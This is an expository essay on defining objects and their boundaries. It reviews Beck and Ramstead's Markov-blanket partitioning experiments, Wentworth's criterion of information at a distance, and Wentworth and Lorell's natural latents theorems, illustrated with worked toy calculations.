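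This score rewards simplicity as well as accuracy. A model with unnecessary latents can produce a wider range of data, so it usually assigns less probability to the observed data. The algorithm therefore favours labels that let a few variables describe the whole system.

A preference of this kind is essential once blankets can move. A fuse with 200 measured locations contains 20,100 unbroken stretches. If the stretch that counts as the object can change at each of 800 moments, there are more than 10³⁴⁰⁰ possible histories. The algorithm doesn't check them all, and it can produce different answers from different starting points.

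It also doesn't test whether the elements have a blanket. The zeros in the equations rule out direct coupling between inside and outside *latents*, whatever the data. A poor score might suggest that this structure doesn't suit the data, but the experiments mainly compare different ways of fitting it.

### The four experiments

Beck and Ramstead tried the algorithm on four simulated systems. For each, they fitted the model to the complete data at least ten times, with 50 rounds of training per run, and showed results from the highest-scoring run, so these are its best results rather than typical ones. They judged the results by whether the labels looked sensible and did not compare them numerically with human labels.

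#### Newton's cradle

Newton's cradle is a row of five hanging balls. If you lift the ball at one end and let go, it hits the row and stops, and the ball at the other end swings out. Beck and Ramstead simulated cradles with zero, one, two or three balls lifted at the start, and gave every ball a small random nudge. An older method that finds fixed blankets from the forces between the balls always selected one object centred on the middle ball, however many balls were swinging.

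The new algorithm kept finding two partitions. In the more common one, the swinging balls at either end were the inside and the nearly stationary balls were the outside. The algorithm labelled balls as blanket only briefly, during collisions, so the blanket was empty most of the time. In the other partition, the stationary balls were the blanket, the balls swinging at one end were the inside, and those swinging at the other end were the outside.

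Beck and Ramstead say that both partitions match how people see the cradle, either as a single pendulum or as two interacting groups of balls. This is plausible, but it means that the same motion supports two answers. In the first partition, the object has no permanent parts either. It is the leftmost ball at one moment and the rightmost ball shortly afterwards, so the algorithm has tracked a swing that passes from ball to ball rather than a particular ball.

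#### A burning fuse

The fuse simulation tests the algorithm on a moving flame, which fixed blankets exclude. Beck and Ramstead simulated 200 flames moving along a line of fuel particles with slightly irregular spacing. They varied the fuel, the oxygen supply and the ignition temperature, so some flames moved steadily, some sped up and slowed down, and some went out. The algorithm received the temperature, fuel and oxygen at 200 locations and 800 moments.

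In the best solution, the inside was the burning zone, the blanket was a strip in front of it and another behind it, and the outside was the rest of the fuse. The labels moved with the flame. In one example, the flame went out at about time 120 and the inside label disappeared with it. The model allowed four dimensions for each of the three groups of latents, but the learned dynamics needed only about six in total.

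Surprisingly, the inside latents tracked how much heat the flame was releasing but mostly failed to track its position, which the outside latents tracked much better. So although the labels picked out the flame, much of the information about it was in the part of the model that described its surroundings.

Some runs produced less sensible results, in which the inside was the burned fuse behind the flame or the blanket was the zone releasing heat. The algorithm gave these solutions lower scores and so rejected them by its own rule. This agreement with human judgement is the best evidence in the paper that a preference for simple models can help to choose between blankets.

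#### The Lorenz attractor

The Lorenz attractor comes from three equations whose solution traces two loops, switching between them at irregular intervals. Beck and Ramstead gave the algorithm only the three coordinates of a single moving point. It labelled the point "inside" when it was near the left loop, "outside" when it was near the right one, and "blanket" while it crossed between them.

There is only one element here, so a boundary has no parts to separate. The labels instead divide up the point's history. Beck and Ramstead suggest interpreting the result as a phase transition, in which one object changes its identity. The example shows that the algorithm can detect a change of behaviour, but also that an "inside" label need not refer to the inside of anything.

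#### A simulated cell

In the last experiment, particles attracted and repelled one another by amounts that depended on distance. They began in a disordered soup, then formed something like a cell with a nucleus and a membrane. Later the membrane developed rotating arms and the nucleus became more compact. Beck and Ramstead allowed the algorithm to find up to 11 objects, each with its own inside and blanket, in a shared environment. It found five:

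- the disordered soup
- the simple membrane
- the membrane with arms
- the loose nucleus
- the compact nucleus

The membrane and the nucleus each appear twice among these five things because their behaviour changed, so the five do not all exist side by side. A person watching the simulation would probably say that one cell had formed and that its two main parts had developed. The algorithm instead gave the same parts new labels when they began to behave differently, so it might also give a flower a new label when it blooms. Eight particles between the nucleus and the membrane switched repeatedly from one label to the other.

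### Parsimony as the deciding rule

Beck and Ramstead write that a blanket merely indicates one possible way to divide a system into two interacting parts, and they accept the objection that the definition is too broad to be useful alone. They say that modeling interesting things requires going beyond the free energy principle and adding a principle for choosing the best partition. They use parsimony, by which the best labels are those that give the most compact description of the whole system.

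They illustrate the idea with a proton. A proton is a complicated collection of smaller particles, but once you have labelled the collection "proton", you know its charge and mass and can predict how it will interact with other things. A label that didn't improve any predictions would carry no information. Parsimony improves on the bare definition of a blanket because it can explain why the flame is a better object than a random stretch of fuse. The flame's behaviour follows a simple pattern that lets you predict what will happen next.

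Beck and Ramstead also say that they attach no metaphysical significance to the labelled objects. The labels are good if they help with prediction, generalisation and data compression. A realist might respond that the labels help because they match something in the world, and the flame supports this view, since it would keep burning along the fuse whether or not anybody modelled it. But a compact model's success doesn't show that its partition is the only good one, and the Newton's cradle experiment produced two that people would recognise.

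Which description is simplest also depends on the modeller's choices. Beck and Ramstead chose what to measure, restricted the latents to linear dynamics, and limited the number of objects and roles. With nonlinear dynamics, a partition that looked complicated could become simple. Once these choices are fixed, the data and the scoring rule determine each partition's score, so the answer is objective relative to a particular kind of model.

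The current algorithm also doesn't provide the predictions that are supposed to justify its labels. Beck and Ramstead acknowledge that it divides systems sensibly but forecasts unreliably. Its linear equations treat any nonlinear behaviour as noise. Because the blanket latents don't influence how the labels change, the model quickly loses track of which elements belong to the object when it stops receiving data. Beck and Ramstead plan to address both problems with more flexible models.

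Possati's *Design, Cups, and Blankets* responds to the choice between blankets in a different way, by adding human purposes. He wants to help designers discover what type of surface a product should have. The most natural partition of the data isn't necessarily the most useful one for this, so his extended algorithm subtracts a penalty from the score whenever a partition fails to meet a design requirement:

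penalty = weight × max(0, |predicted value − target value| − tolerance)

Suppose a designer wants the outer surface of a cup to stay at 40°C, give or take 5°C. If the fitted model predicts 43°C, there is no penalty. If it predicts 50°C, the temperature exceeds the allowed range by 5°C, and the weight determines how much this counts against the partition.

Modest requirements make little difference when the data strongly favour one boundary, but when several boundaries fit the data equally well, they determine which one is chosen. If the data contain no information, the requirements alone determine the type of surface. This is reasonable for design, where somebody has a purpose in mind, but two designers with the same measurements and different requirements could end up with different boundaries.

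## Drawing the boundary where distant things learn least

Every region has a Markov blanket, so a rule for finding objects has to rank regions. Beck and Ramstead rank them by how compactly a model can describe the whole system. In *Pointing to a Flower*, Wentworth ranks them by how much you need to know about a region to predict things far away from it.

He splits the variables of a low-level description into three groups: the candidate object X, everything far away (Y), and a noisy zone between them (Z). Noise in Z wipes out most of the detail in X. Whatever still matters to Y is the summary f(X), which satisfies:

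p(Y | X) = p(Y | f(X))

Once you know f(X), the rest of X doesn't help you predict anything far away. Wentworth's earlier post, *Abstraction = Information at a Distance*, gives the example of an astronomer predicting the path of the sun. She can treat the other stars as points, because at such distances only a star's total mass and centre of mass matter.

The three groups extend through time as well as space, so a candidate object is a region of spacetime. The user's outline fixes what X contains at time zero, and the criterion has to determine the rest. Wentworth proposes that the true flower's boundary makes f(X) locally minimal, meaning that small changes to it would make the summary larger.

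We can measure a summary's size by how much an exact summary must include, or by the mutual information between X and Y. Suppose a bit inside the flower reaches a distant spot through a chain of ten copies, each with a 10% chance of error. The spot shares less than 0.01 bits of information with the original, but its probabilities still depend slightly on that bit, so an exact summary would have to include the whole bit. By the first measure, noise shrinks the summary only if it erases a detail completely. Mutual information is better for Wentworth's purpose because it gives a faint trace little weight. The examples below avoid this problem, since each detail either gets out intact or doesn't get out at all.

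### A moving thing with 103 bits

Wentworth gives no numbers, but a toy case shows how the argument works. A thing has 100 internal bits, which are independent and don't change, and 3 surface bits that affect its distant surroundings. It is inside the outline at time zero, then moves somewhere else. For now, this example assumes that everything outside the boundary counts as far away.

| Boundary after time zero | Information leaked |
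|---|---|
| Follows the whole thing | 3 bits |
| Leaves behind a part with 10 internal bits | 13 bits |
| Stays at the starting place | 103 bits |
| Expands to include the entire world | 0 bits |

Only the surface bits get out if the boundary follows the thing. If the boundary stays behind, the thing ends up outside it with its 100 internal bits. The outside then contains a complete record of what was inside at time zero, so the leak is 103 bits.

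In a real flower, the surface bits correspond to things like its shape and colour, which affect air currents, raindrops and the eyes of anyone looking at it. The internal bits correspond to the arrangement of its cells and veins. You can apply the criterion without knowing this arrangement, as long as you believe that it exists and will be much the same tomorrow.

The proposal thereby avoids the counterexamples to the simpler definitions. Molecules can come and go as long as the arrangement persists. A similar-looking flower has different veins, so it counts as a different object. Water wipes out fine detail at least as well as air does, so a bucket of water is not a counterexample. Expansion microscopy preserves the structure it enlarges, which is why biologists find it useful. Once the flower has rotted, its old arrangement has little bearing on anything later, so the boundary can end.

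The last row of the table shows why Wentworth asks for a local minimum. A boundary around the entire world leaks nothing because nothing is left outside. But he doesn't define a small change to a boundary, which a local minimum requires. The leak also doesn't determine exactly where the flower stops. If you include a thin layer of air around the petals, the details of that air soon disappear and the total is still 3 bits.

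### How far is far away?

The result also depends on the width of the noisy zone. In *Abstraction = Information at a Distance*, which variables count as "nearby" depends on the application. They might be close in space and time, or neighbours in a graph.

Wentworth imagines an outer boundary three metres from the flower. If somebody then moves the pot by one metre, the flower is still within the noisy zone of a boundary that stayed behind, so its internal bits haven't reached anything that counts as far away. That boundary and one that moved with the flower both leak 3 bits, so the criterion doesn't favour either. A narrower zone would locate the flower more precisely but wipe out less of its detail.

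In AXRP's *15 – Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, a 2022 podcast interview, Wentworth defines distance using nested Markov blankets. They can be like the layers of an onion, but they don't have to be surfaces in space. Information about the centre can only stay the same or decrease from one blanket to the next, so it eventually levels off. His "telephone theorem" states that information remains relevant over arbitrarily long distances only if it is conserved almost perfectly along the way.

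This helps explain why summaries can be small, but everyday objects matter at moderate distances. You can see how fast a gear is turning from across a room, though not from another galaxy. The theorem describes what happens in the limit and doesn't specify the distance at which to look for a gear.

The summary of an object can also depend on direction. Daniel Filan, the podcast's host, imagined a house with two directional antennas, one broadcasting *The Simpsons* and the other the heart rates of everybody inside. Wentworth agreed that a series of blankets extending in one direction could give a different abstraction from a series in another. The summary of the house would then depend on which distant things you wanted to predict.

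### Testing the criterion on half the thing

We can also use the toy case to test whether the criterion favors whole things over arbitrary parts, a calculation Wentworth did not do. Suppose the left half of the thing has 50 internal bits and 2 surface bits, and the right half has 50 internal bits and 1 surface bit. All the bits are independent, and the initial outline surrounds only the left half.

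A boundary that follows the left half leaks its 2 surface bits. The right half is outside, but it contains no information about the left half's interior, so it adds nothing to the leak. The boundary around the whole thing leaks 3 bits, so by this measure half the thing is at least as good an object as the whole.

An outline around the whole thing works better. If the boundary later drops the right half, 50 internal bits that started inside end up outside, and the leak rises from 3 bits to 53. So the criterion keeps the boundary around whatever the user outlined, but it doesn't correct an outline that left out half the thing.

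The boundary around the whole leaks less than the boundary around one half if the two halves share enough information. Suppose 20 of the left half's internal bits are copies of bits in the right half. The boundary around the left half then leaks 22 bits, while the boundary around the whole still leaks 3. This result holds only if the right half is treated as far away. If it belongs to the noisy zone, as physical distance would suggest, the copies are not counted and the left half leaks 2 bits again.

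The halves of a real flower share information. Veins continue from one side to the other, and cells on both sides contain almost the same DNA. But if a clone of the flower grows across the garden, the DNA already has a distant copy, so it adds nothing to the leak when the boundary cuts the flower in half. The halves also move together, but distant observers can already see where the flower is. To explain why a whole flower is a better object than half of one, the criterion needs either enough hidden information shared between the halves or an extra condition, such as requiring the parts to hold together when something pushes on them.

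### Determinism, microwaves and gerrymandered boundaries

Wentworth raises several objections himself, starting with determinism. Mutual information requires uncertainty. If you knew exactly where every molecule was and would be, no variable would have any entropy, and every boundary would leak 0 bits. The uncertainty could come from quantum noise, random initial conditions or an observer's ignorance. He finds the last option natural but unsatisfying, because a superintelligence that knew the position of every molecule should still be able to use the concept of a flower.

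His solution is to require that f(X) also predict the effects of interventions. If two arrangements of X have the same summary, forcing X into either one must have the same effect on distant variables. *Abstraction = Information at a Distance* illustrates this with a drive from San Francisco to Los Angeles. The route through the Bay Area doesn't affect planning for the Los Angeles end, as long as the driver reaches the right highway at about the right time.

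Chaos complicates this solution. In the AXRP interview, Wentworth says each collision between billiard balls roughly doubles the error in a ball's direction. At that rate, an error of one nanometre would exceed the width of a ball after about 26 collisions. If molecules in the garden behave similarly, moving one molecule inside the flower will eventually change the positions of molecules everywhere. An exact summary of the effects of interventions would have to include almost every molecule, wherever the boundary was drawn.

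Wentworth expects chaos to make such tiny interventions look like noise, but he admits that this answer is "very hand-wavy". They would look like noise only to an observer who couldn't track the details, so the answer still depends on a limited observer, which the appeal to causes was supposed to avoid. His partial defence is that any observer inside the world is made of far fewer atoms than the rest of it and so can't record all their states. That would make the ignorance unavoidable, although different observers could still be ignorant of different things.

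A second difficulty is that microwaves might carry fine detail out of the flower without the air wiping it out. Wentworth replies that the boundaries separate sets of variables, so the microwaves can count as "nearby" wherever they are. They matter only if they carry information to another object. Unless someone has set up an instrument to detect them, the details should soon disappear among the molecules the microwaves hit.

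But people do build such instruments. Suppose a scanner records all 100 internal bits of the toy thing on a distant disk. A boundary that follows the thing now leaks 103 bits, the same as one that stays behind, so the criterion no longer distinguishes them. You could count the disk as nearby as well, but then you are choosing what counts as far away to get the right object. Wentworth's reply also defines the far-away variables as those inside other high-level objects, so a program would have to find all the objects together, rather than the flower first and then the rest of the garden.

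The last difficulty concerns gerrymandered boundaries. A boundary that follows the thing plus every particle that interacts with it might leak even less than 3 bits. Wentworth's remedy is to charge for complicated boundaries:

score = information in f(X) + complexity of the boundary

The best boundary has the lowest score. Suppose it takes 40 bits to describe the path of the toy thing or of any particle. The boundary that follows the thing leaks 3 bits, so it scores 3 + 40 = 43. A boundary that also follows 1,000 particles scores more than 40,000, even if it leaks nothing. A box that stays at the starting place might take only 10 bits to describe, but it leaks 103 bits, so it scores 113.

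The penalty for description length can also favour the wrong boundary. If the wind blew the object around so erratically that its path took 200 bits to describe, the stationary box would score better. This is unlikely to matter for a flower, which has far more than 100 bits of stable detail, but it could matter for something small and simple. A smooth bubble around a flower is also easier to describe than the edge of every petal, and it may leak no more information. Code that chose the bubble would track the flower but fail to render it without the background.

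Wentworth doesn't say how to measure the complexity of a boundary. How long a path's description is depends on the language and on how precisely you record positions. A language with a short name for "the surface of the flower" would give the right boundary a short description, but anyone who could define that name would already have solved the problem of where to draw the boundary.

### Petals, half-flowers and a cubic metre of air

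In the discussion under *Pointing to a Flower*, a commenter asked how the program could tell that the user didn't mean a petal. Wentworth replied that the boundary of a petal should also be a local minimum, but it doesn't match the initial outline.

The same commenter mentioned "this cubic meter of air". Wentworth denied that it had a locally minimal boundary, and his criterion supports him. Collisions quickly destroy the arrangement of the molecules, so no later region contains much information about it. The different ways of following the air over time therefore leak about the same amount of information, and none is a clear minimum.

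Wentworth gave the same verdict on the north half of a flower, with less justification. A gardener could mark the northern cells with ink and find most of them again the next day. Wentworth accepted the flower minus one cell as a well-defined object for this reason. The half-thing calculation suggests that his criterion would also track the northern half, unless its hidden details were closely connected with those of the southern half.

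Singling out cell number 13,749,788,206 takes about 34 bits, and leaving it out does little to reduce the leak, so with the complexity penalty the complete flower should score better. A flat cut through the middle of the flower takes far fewer bits to describe, so the penalty counts less against it.

Wentworth also considered how a culture might come to have a word for the north half of a flower. Perhaps that side gets more sun, so people can learn something about the wider world from its condition. He said the subjective part is choosing which "far-away" things interest us. Once people have chosen them, the criterion determines which boundaries are good.

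He conceded that many locally minimal boundaries exist and that people switch between them, thinking of a flower sometimes as one thing, sometimes as petals, leaves and a stem, and sometimes as cells. But he maintained that the choice is highly constrained, because different cultures mostly recognise similar objects and none has a word for a particular cubic metre of air. He cited no evidence for this, though it is plausible. Such agreement is also weaker support than it seems, since people everywhere have similar eyes, hands and needs, which could explain it just as well as the leaked information does.

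If good boundaries are sparse, a user could draw a rough outline and let the program move it to the closest local minimum. This would be an advantage over a rule that accepts every region, but it depends on the gaps between good boundaries. A thing with independent parts may have a good boundary around every combination of its parts.

Other commenters brought up the ship of Theseus, whose planks are replaced one by one while someone builds a second ship from the old ones. Wentworth said his method would yield more than one acceptable boundary. The old planks keep their internal structure in the second ship, but the nails connecting them may end up in different places. Which ship counts as the original depends on whether the things affected by those connections are nearby or far away. If someone rebuilt the ship molecule for molecule, all the information would carry over, and he thinks it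 would count as the same ship under his method. He regards the ambiguity in the ordinary case as a success, because people also find that case ambiguous.

### The proposed test on a wave

Wentworth wrote that the approach could be formalised but had not been yet. Since simulating every molecule in a garden is impractical, he suggested testing it on a wave. A wave moves, passes through different particles and can change shape when it hits an obstacle, and there may be similar waves nearby. One commenter liked the idea but thought a wave might be too clean an example, because it avoids problems such as telling a flower from its petals.

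The flower argument also depends on the flower carrying a large amount of hidden structure from place to place, and a wave has much less of this. What persists in a water wave is mainly its height, shape and speed, which affect distant things anyway. In the toy case, the wave would have 3 surface bits and no internal bits, so a boundary would leak 3 bits whether it followed the wave or stayed behind. The criterion could still work if the wave had fine, lasting features that were undetectable from a distance, but it might fail for a smooth swell.

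A web search found no published attempt at the wave test. Wentworth's later project update, *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, explains why such experiments are difficult. To calculate what distant variables reveal, a program has to average over all the noise in between, and doing this by brute force takes time that grows very rapidly with the number of variables. Even writing down how patches of wood in one part of a chair depend on those in another would take an exponentially large table.

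He had a working proof of concept for linear systems and hoped to extend it to chaotic ones by treating each small region as approximately linear. This failed because chaos depends on how trajectories leave a region and later return close to where they started, which you cannot see by examining the region alone. He then went back to theory.

Slides from a talk by Wentworth show a very small summary. They list the strengths of the separate linear relationships in a covariance matrix, starting with about 598,000, 121, 0.19 and 0.001. The first is nearly 5,000 times as strong as the second, so one or two numbers would capture almost all of the linear dependence. This supports the idea that little information matters at a distance, but a test of the boundary criterion would also have to vary the boundary and check whether it settled on an object.

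## Natural latents and what separate parts of the world both reveal

The leaked-information criterion measures how much you need to know about one candidate object to predict distant things. Wentworth's later paper with David Lorell, *Natural Latents* (2025), treats two parts of the world symmetrically. It defines a natural latent as a variable that you could work out from either part alone and that explains everything the two parts have in common.

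In their setting, two modellers, Alice and Bob, observe the same two parts of the world, X1 and X2, which could be two regions of a garden or one region on two different days. Alice and Bob assign the same probability to every combination of values of X1 and X2, but they may explain those probabilities with completely different latents. Quine had pointed out that theories can agree on every prediction and still differ radically in their internal structure.

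Wentworth and Lorell ask when Alice can be certain that anyone who knew Bob's latent could work out hers. They say they want to learn when people can reliably translate concepts between humans and AI systems, between cultures, or between old and new scientific theories.

### Mediation and redundancy

A latent L has to meet two conditions to be natural:

mediation: p(X1, X2 | L) = p(X1 | L) × p(X2 | L)
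redundancy: L = f₁(X1) = f₂(X2)

Mediation means that X1 and X2 are independent given L, which is the Markov blanket condition with L in place of the blanket. Redundancy means that L can be computed from X1 alone or from X2 alone, and the two results always agree.

*Natural Latents: The Concepts*, a less formal post, illustrates both conditions with an art project. One person draws random green and purple lines, and a second person copies only the green lines and adds new random purple ones. The green lines are a natural latent between the two drawings, because both drawings contain all of them and the purple lines are independent. The whole first drawing would satisfy mediation but not redundancy, since you can't recover its purple lines from the second. Half of the green lines would satisfy redundancy, but they would fail mediation because the drawings would still share the other half.

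Real cases rarely satisfy either condition exactly, so Wentworth and Lorell measure the errors in bits:

mediation error = I(X1; X2 | L)
redundancy error = the larger of H(L | X1) and H(L | X2)

The first is the information that the parts still share when you know L. The second is the uncertainty about L that remains after you observe the less informative part. An earlier version of the theory allowed L to be partly random even given all the observations. In the post introducing *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell say they have since proved that whenever a natural latent of that kind exists, a deterministic one exists too.

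### Any mediator determines any redundant latent

The central theorem is that if a latent M satisfies mediation over some parts, and a latent R satisfies redundancy over the same parts, then M determines R.

The reason is that X1 and X2 are independent once M is fixed, so anything you calculate from X1 is independent of anything you calculate from X2. But you can calculate R from either part, and the two answers always agree. If R could still be 0 or 1 with equal probability, two independent calculations of it would disagree half the time. So R must have just one value for each value of M.

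A similar argument covers the approximate case. For two parts, it gives:

H(R | M) ≤ I(X1; X2 | M) + H(R | X1) + H(R | X2)

So if M nearly mediates and each part nearly reveals R, then M nearly determines R. Wentworth and Lorell bound the error in this conclusion by the mediation error plus twice the redundancy error.

Suppose Alice and Bob each have a natural latent over the same two parts. Alice's determines Bob's, because hers is a mediator and his is redundant. By the same reasoning, Bob's determines Alice's, so the two contain the same information, although Alice and Bob may label its values differently. A natural latent is also the smallest mediator, because every other mediator determines it, and the largest redundant latent, because it determines every other redundant latent.

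Alice's guarantee requires only that Bob's latent mediate, not that it be natural. He may track a lot of irrelevant detail, in which case you can work out her latent from his but not the reverse.

### Why only natural latents guarantee translation

Wentworth and Lorell also prove the converse. Suppose Alice's latent mediates between the parts, and she wants a guarantee that Bob's latent determines hers whatever mediator he uses. Bob could use X1 as his mediator, since once you know X1, observing it again tells you nothing more about X2. So X1 must determine Alice's latent. He could also use X2, so X2 must determine it too. These two requirements are the redundancy condition, so her latent must be natural.

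The proof needs the guarantee to hold for every possible Bob, as a commenter on *Natural Latents* stressed. Alice and a particular Bob could share a latent that isn't natural, perhaps because they went to the same school. They would understand each other, but Alice couldn't have known that from the statistics of X1 and X2 alone.

### Two thousand flips of a coin

Wentworth and Lorell test the first theorem on a coin of unknown bias, with every bias between 0 and 1 equally likely at the start. Someone flips the coin 1,000 times, notes the median result (the side that came up more often), then repeats this with another 1,000 flips.

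The two batches are independent given the bias, so the bias is an exact mediator. The median of the first batch is approximately redundant, because the first batch determines it and you can usually guess it from the second. A coin that favoured heads in the first batch will probably do so in the second. The uncertainty about the median that remains after seeing the second batch, computed over all possible pairs of head counts, is about 0.058 bits.

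A rough estimate gives nearly the same figure. A batch of 1,000 flips determines the bias to within about 0.03, so the median is seriously in doubt only if the bias lies between 0.47 and 0.53. This happens about 6% of the time and leaves up to 1 bit of uncertainty, for an average of roughly 0.06 bits.

The theorem then implies that the bias determines the median to within 0 + 2 × 0.058 ≈ 0.12 bits. If you count the two redundancy errors separately, the bound falls to 0.058 bits, because the first batch determines its own median exactly. A normal approximation suggests the true figure is about 0.04 bits.

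However, the median is not a natural latent. By the same approximation, the two batches share about 3.9 bits of information, and the median accounts for less than 1 bit of this, leaving a mediation error of about 2.9 bits. A finer summary could record which of ten equal bands the first batch's share of heads falls into. This lowers the mediation error to about 1 bit but raises the redundancy error to about 0.4 bits, because the second batch may fall in a different band. The bias of a coin is a standard example of an approximate natural latent, but no choice of bands makes both errors negligible.

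### When natural latents exist

An exact natural latent exists only if the parts are independent given some quantity that each of them determines exactly. The two linked coins that land alike 80% of the time don't meet this condition. Every combination of heads and tails can occur, so the only quantity you can calculate with certainty from either coin alone is a constant, and conditioning on a constant leaves the coins still sharing 0.28 bits. Conditioning on the first coin's value does make them independent, but that value remains uncertain by 0.72 bits once you have seen the second coin.

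More generally, if every value of X1 can occur with every value of X2, only a constant is exactly redundant. Pearl's uniqueness result for Markov boundaries holds in precisely those cases. Natural latents depend on the kind of duplication that gives a variable many Markov boundaries.

*Natural Latents: The Concepts* gives three flips of a coin of unknown bias as a case with no natural latent. The bias mediates, but one flip gives very little information about it. Any redundant latent would have to be computable from the first flip alone, so it could only be that flip or a constant, and the other two flips don't reveal the first. A commenter asked how three flips could differ in principle from 1,000. The reply was that they don't, and the approximation is just much worse with three.

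A gas at equilibrium comes closer to the ideal. Its temperature can be estimated very precisely from any chunk that is small compared with the container but still holds a great many molecules. Given the temperature, chunks that are not too close together are approximately independent, because chaotic collisions wipe out the finer details. Temperature is therefore an approximate natural latent over the chunks. If the gas is in a piston that can expand or let gas in and out, the latent must also include the pressure and the density of molecules, though by the ideal gas law any two of the three determine the third.

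Neighbouring chunks violate mediation, since a molecule can cross from one to the other. Wentworth and Lorell avoid this problem by choosing chunks far enough apart. They expect many such choices to give the same latent.

### The same variables, divided differently

The theorems assume that Alice and Bob agree on how to divide what they observe into X1 and X2. A small example shows how much depends on this. Let A and B be independent fair bits, each with two copies, so that A1 = A2 and B1 = B2. The natural latent depends on how you group the four variables:

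| Division into parts | Natural latent |
|---|---|
| {A1, B1} and {A2, B2} | Both bits |
| {A1} and {A2, B1, B2} | The value of A |
| {A1, A2} and {B1, B2} | A constant, with 0 bits |
| {A1}, {A2}, {B1} and {B2} | None |

In the first row, each part reveals both bits, and once you know them, no dependence between the parts is left to explain. In the third row, the two parts are independent, so a constant mediates between them. In the last row, a redundant latent must be computable from each variable alone. Only a constant meets that condition, and it doesn't explain why A1 matches A2.

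Suppose A and B are the colours of two cups, and 1 and 2 label each cup's left and right halves. Dividing the world into the two cups gives an empty latent. Dividing it into left halves and right halves gives an informative one, although nobody would regard the two left halves as an object.

You also can't tell from the two-bit latent that there are two cups. The pair "colour of A, colour of B" contains the same information as "colour of A, whether the colours match", and they count as one latent under the theorem. In *Natural Abstractions*, a review of Wentworth's earlier work, Chan, Lang and Jenner (2023) had already noted that the mathematics defined all the redundant information in a system at once and had no way to separate it into distinct concepts. In the cup example you could isolate A by comparing the results for several divisions, but you would need a rule for which divisions to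 compare.

Like Markov blankets, redundant information depends on the choice of variables. Chan, Lang and Jenner imagine two particles on a line that are always either both to the left of zero or both to the right, so each particle's position reveals the side. If you describe the pair by its centre of mass and the distance between the particles, only the centre of mass reveals the side, and the redundancy disappears.

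Wentworth replied that the local causal structure of the world strongly favours one way of dividing it. It makes no sense to use variables that mix the states of five distant patches of space. Describing each patch in different terms is harmless, because a natural latent depends only on what information each part contains. One reviewer remained doubtful and thought the centre of mass was a perfectly reasonable variable for many particles. A chain of small, local changes of description can also add up to one that mixes everything.

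Locality is a good reason to start with patches of space, but it doesn't determine which patches to put in X1 and which in X2. Even if the four variables in the table were all local patches, the natural latent would still range from two bits to none, depending on how they are grouped.

### Other criticisms and replies

The theorems also assume that Alice and Bob make exactly the same predictions. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures*, a 2024 post by Wentworth and Lorell, considers predictions that agree only approximately. Suppose Bob gives a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰ to a hypothesis that Alice accepts. Fifty bits of evidence, far less than the information in a photograph, would persuade him of her view. Until he gets that evidence, his natural latents come from other hypotheses and may be quite different from hers.

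Not everyone considered this a flaw. One commenter pointed out that a short paper reporting a decisive experiment can rightly change how scientists divide up a system. In the discussion of *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures*, another commenter doubted that two agents who had learned from somewhat different data would differ in the way the counterexample requires.

A follow-up post, *A Robust Natural Latent Over A Mixed Distribution*, gives a partial remedy. If a latent is natural over a weighted mixture of several models and stays natural when the weights change, then it is approximately natural over each model separately. The motivating question was what makes the redness of a marker the same as the redness of a car.

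Chan, Lang and Jenner raised the further problem that Bob's latent could determine Alice's without anyone being able to compute the translation. Similarly, some codes are easy to apply but practically impossible to reverse, so an encoded message can contain all the information in the original and still be unreadable. Wentworth agreed and said he had been working mainly on this problem. The 2025 theorems don't solve it, and Wentworth and Lorell claim only that natural latents make translation possible in principle.

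The 2025 paper does better on another of the review's complaints, that the theorems of the time applied only in the limit of infinite distance. Wentworth had accepted this point too, and admitted that finite cases were harder than he had expected. The 2025 theorems apply to any two parts of a finite system and quantify the error.

The reviewers also found no theorem showing that different minds will learn the same concepts, and few experiments that tested this. *Abstractions are not Natural*, a 2024 post, disputes the claim that a wide variety of minds should converge on the same concepts. Wentworth and Lorell's theorem doesn't settle the matter, because it assumes that Alice uses a natural latent and doesn't show that she will. Their reasons for expecting her to are informal. A mind with limited memory would benefit from the smallest summary that still explains how the parts are related,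 and a mind that can't rely on any single observation would benefit from information that appears in many places.

*Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers* (2026) studies convergence with a different method. It represents world models as transducers, machines that turn a sequence of inputs into a sequence of outputs, and investigates whether different machines that implement the same dynamics share structure. According to its introduction, neural networks trained for similar tasks sometimes converge to some degree, but it is unclear how far this goes.

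### A chair over time and from several sides

*Natural Latents: The Concepts* uses two natural latents to explain why people see a wooden chair as one rigid object. The first is the chair's geometry, which is natural over time. You can observe it at any moment, and under a simple model the positions of the chair's parts at widely separated times are independent given the geometry. The second is the chair's position and orientation, which are natural over its parts at a single moment. If you know the geometry, you can work out where the rest of the chair is from any one part, and the small vibrations of different parts are roughly independent.

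The second latent holds only if you ignore sound and heat, which travel through the wood and link neighbouring parts. The less well such assumptions hold, the less useful it is to treat the chair as a rigid body, so being an object is a matter of degree. This also explains why solids seem more like objects than gases do. If you cool a gas until it solidifies, you can begin to infer from each piece where the others are.

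The same approach works for an object seen from several sides. Let X1 be a photograph of a cup from the front and X2 one from the back. Both show the cup's height and the colour of its glaze, so these belong to the natural latent. A picture painted on the front appears in only one photograph, so it is not part of the latent, even though the painted surface is part of the cup. Photographs from the left and the right might both show the edge of the picture, which would give a different latent.

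Not every object can be identified from each of its parts. A commenter on *Natural Latents: The Concepts* pointed out that you can't tell from a single atom whether it belongs to a dog, a cat or an elephant. A co-author of the post conceded that full redundancy is the wrong condition for most everyday concepts. A weaker version, which requires only that you can recover the latent after ignoring any one part, is too weak, because you could ignore far more than one atom and still recognise the dog.

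One suggestion is to require that a random 2% of the atoms usually be enough to recognise the dog, but the obvious way of making this precise doesn't work. Variables can together carry information that none of them carries alone. If one variable is a random bit and another records whether that bit matches a secret bit, you need both to learn the secret. More elaborate versions of this example satisfy the 2% rule even though no single variable reveals anything. These versions need enormous variables, so limiting how much information each variable can hold might make the rule work.

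### From a shared variable to a boundary

A natural latent is a quantity, such as a temperature or an orientation, but the code in the garden task has to return a region of space. The theorem takes the regions X1 and X2 as given and provides no rule for finding them.

The toy thing with 100 lasting internal bits shows what such a rule might look like. Let X1 be the region the thing occupies today, ignoring its surface bits. The natural latent has 100 bits if X2 is the region the thing occupies tomorrow, and none if X2 is the place it has left. So you could follow the thing by choosing the later region that gives the largest latent. But the whole garden tomorrow gives the same 100 bits, because it also contains the thing. To get a tight boundary, you would also have to prefer small regions, and the theorem doesn't provide that condition.

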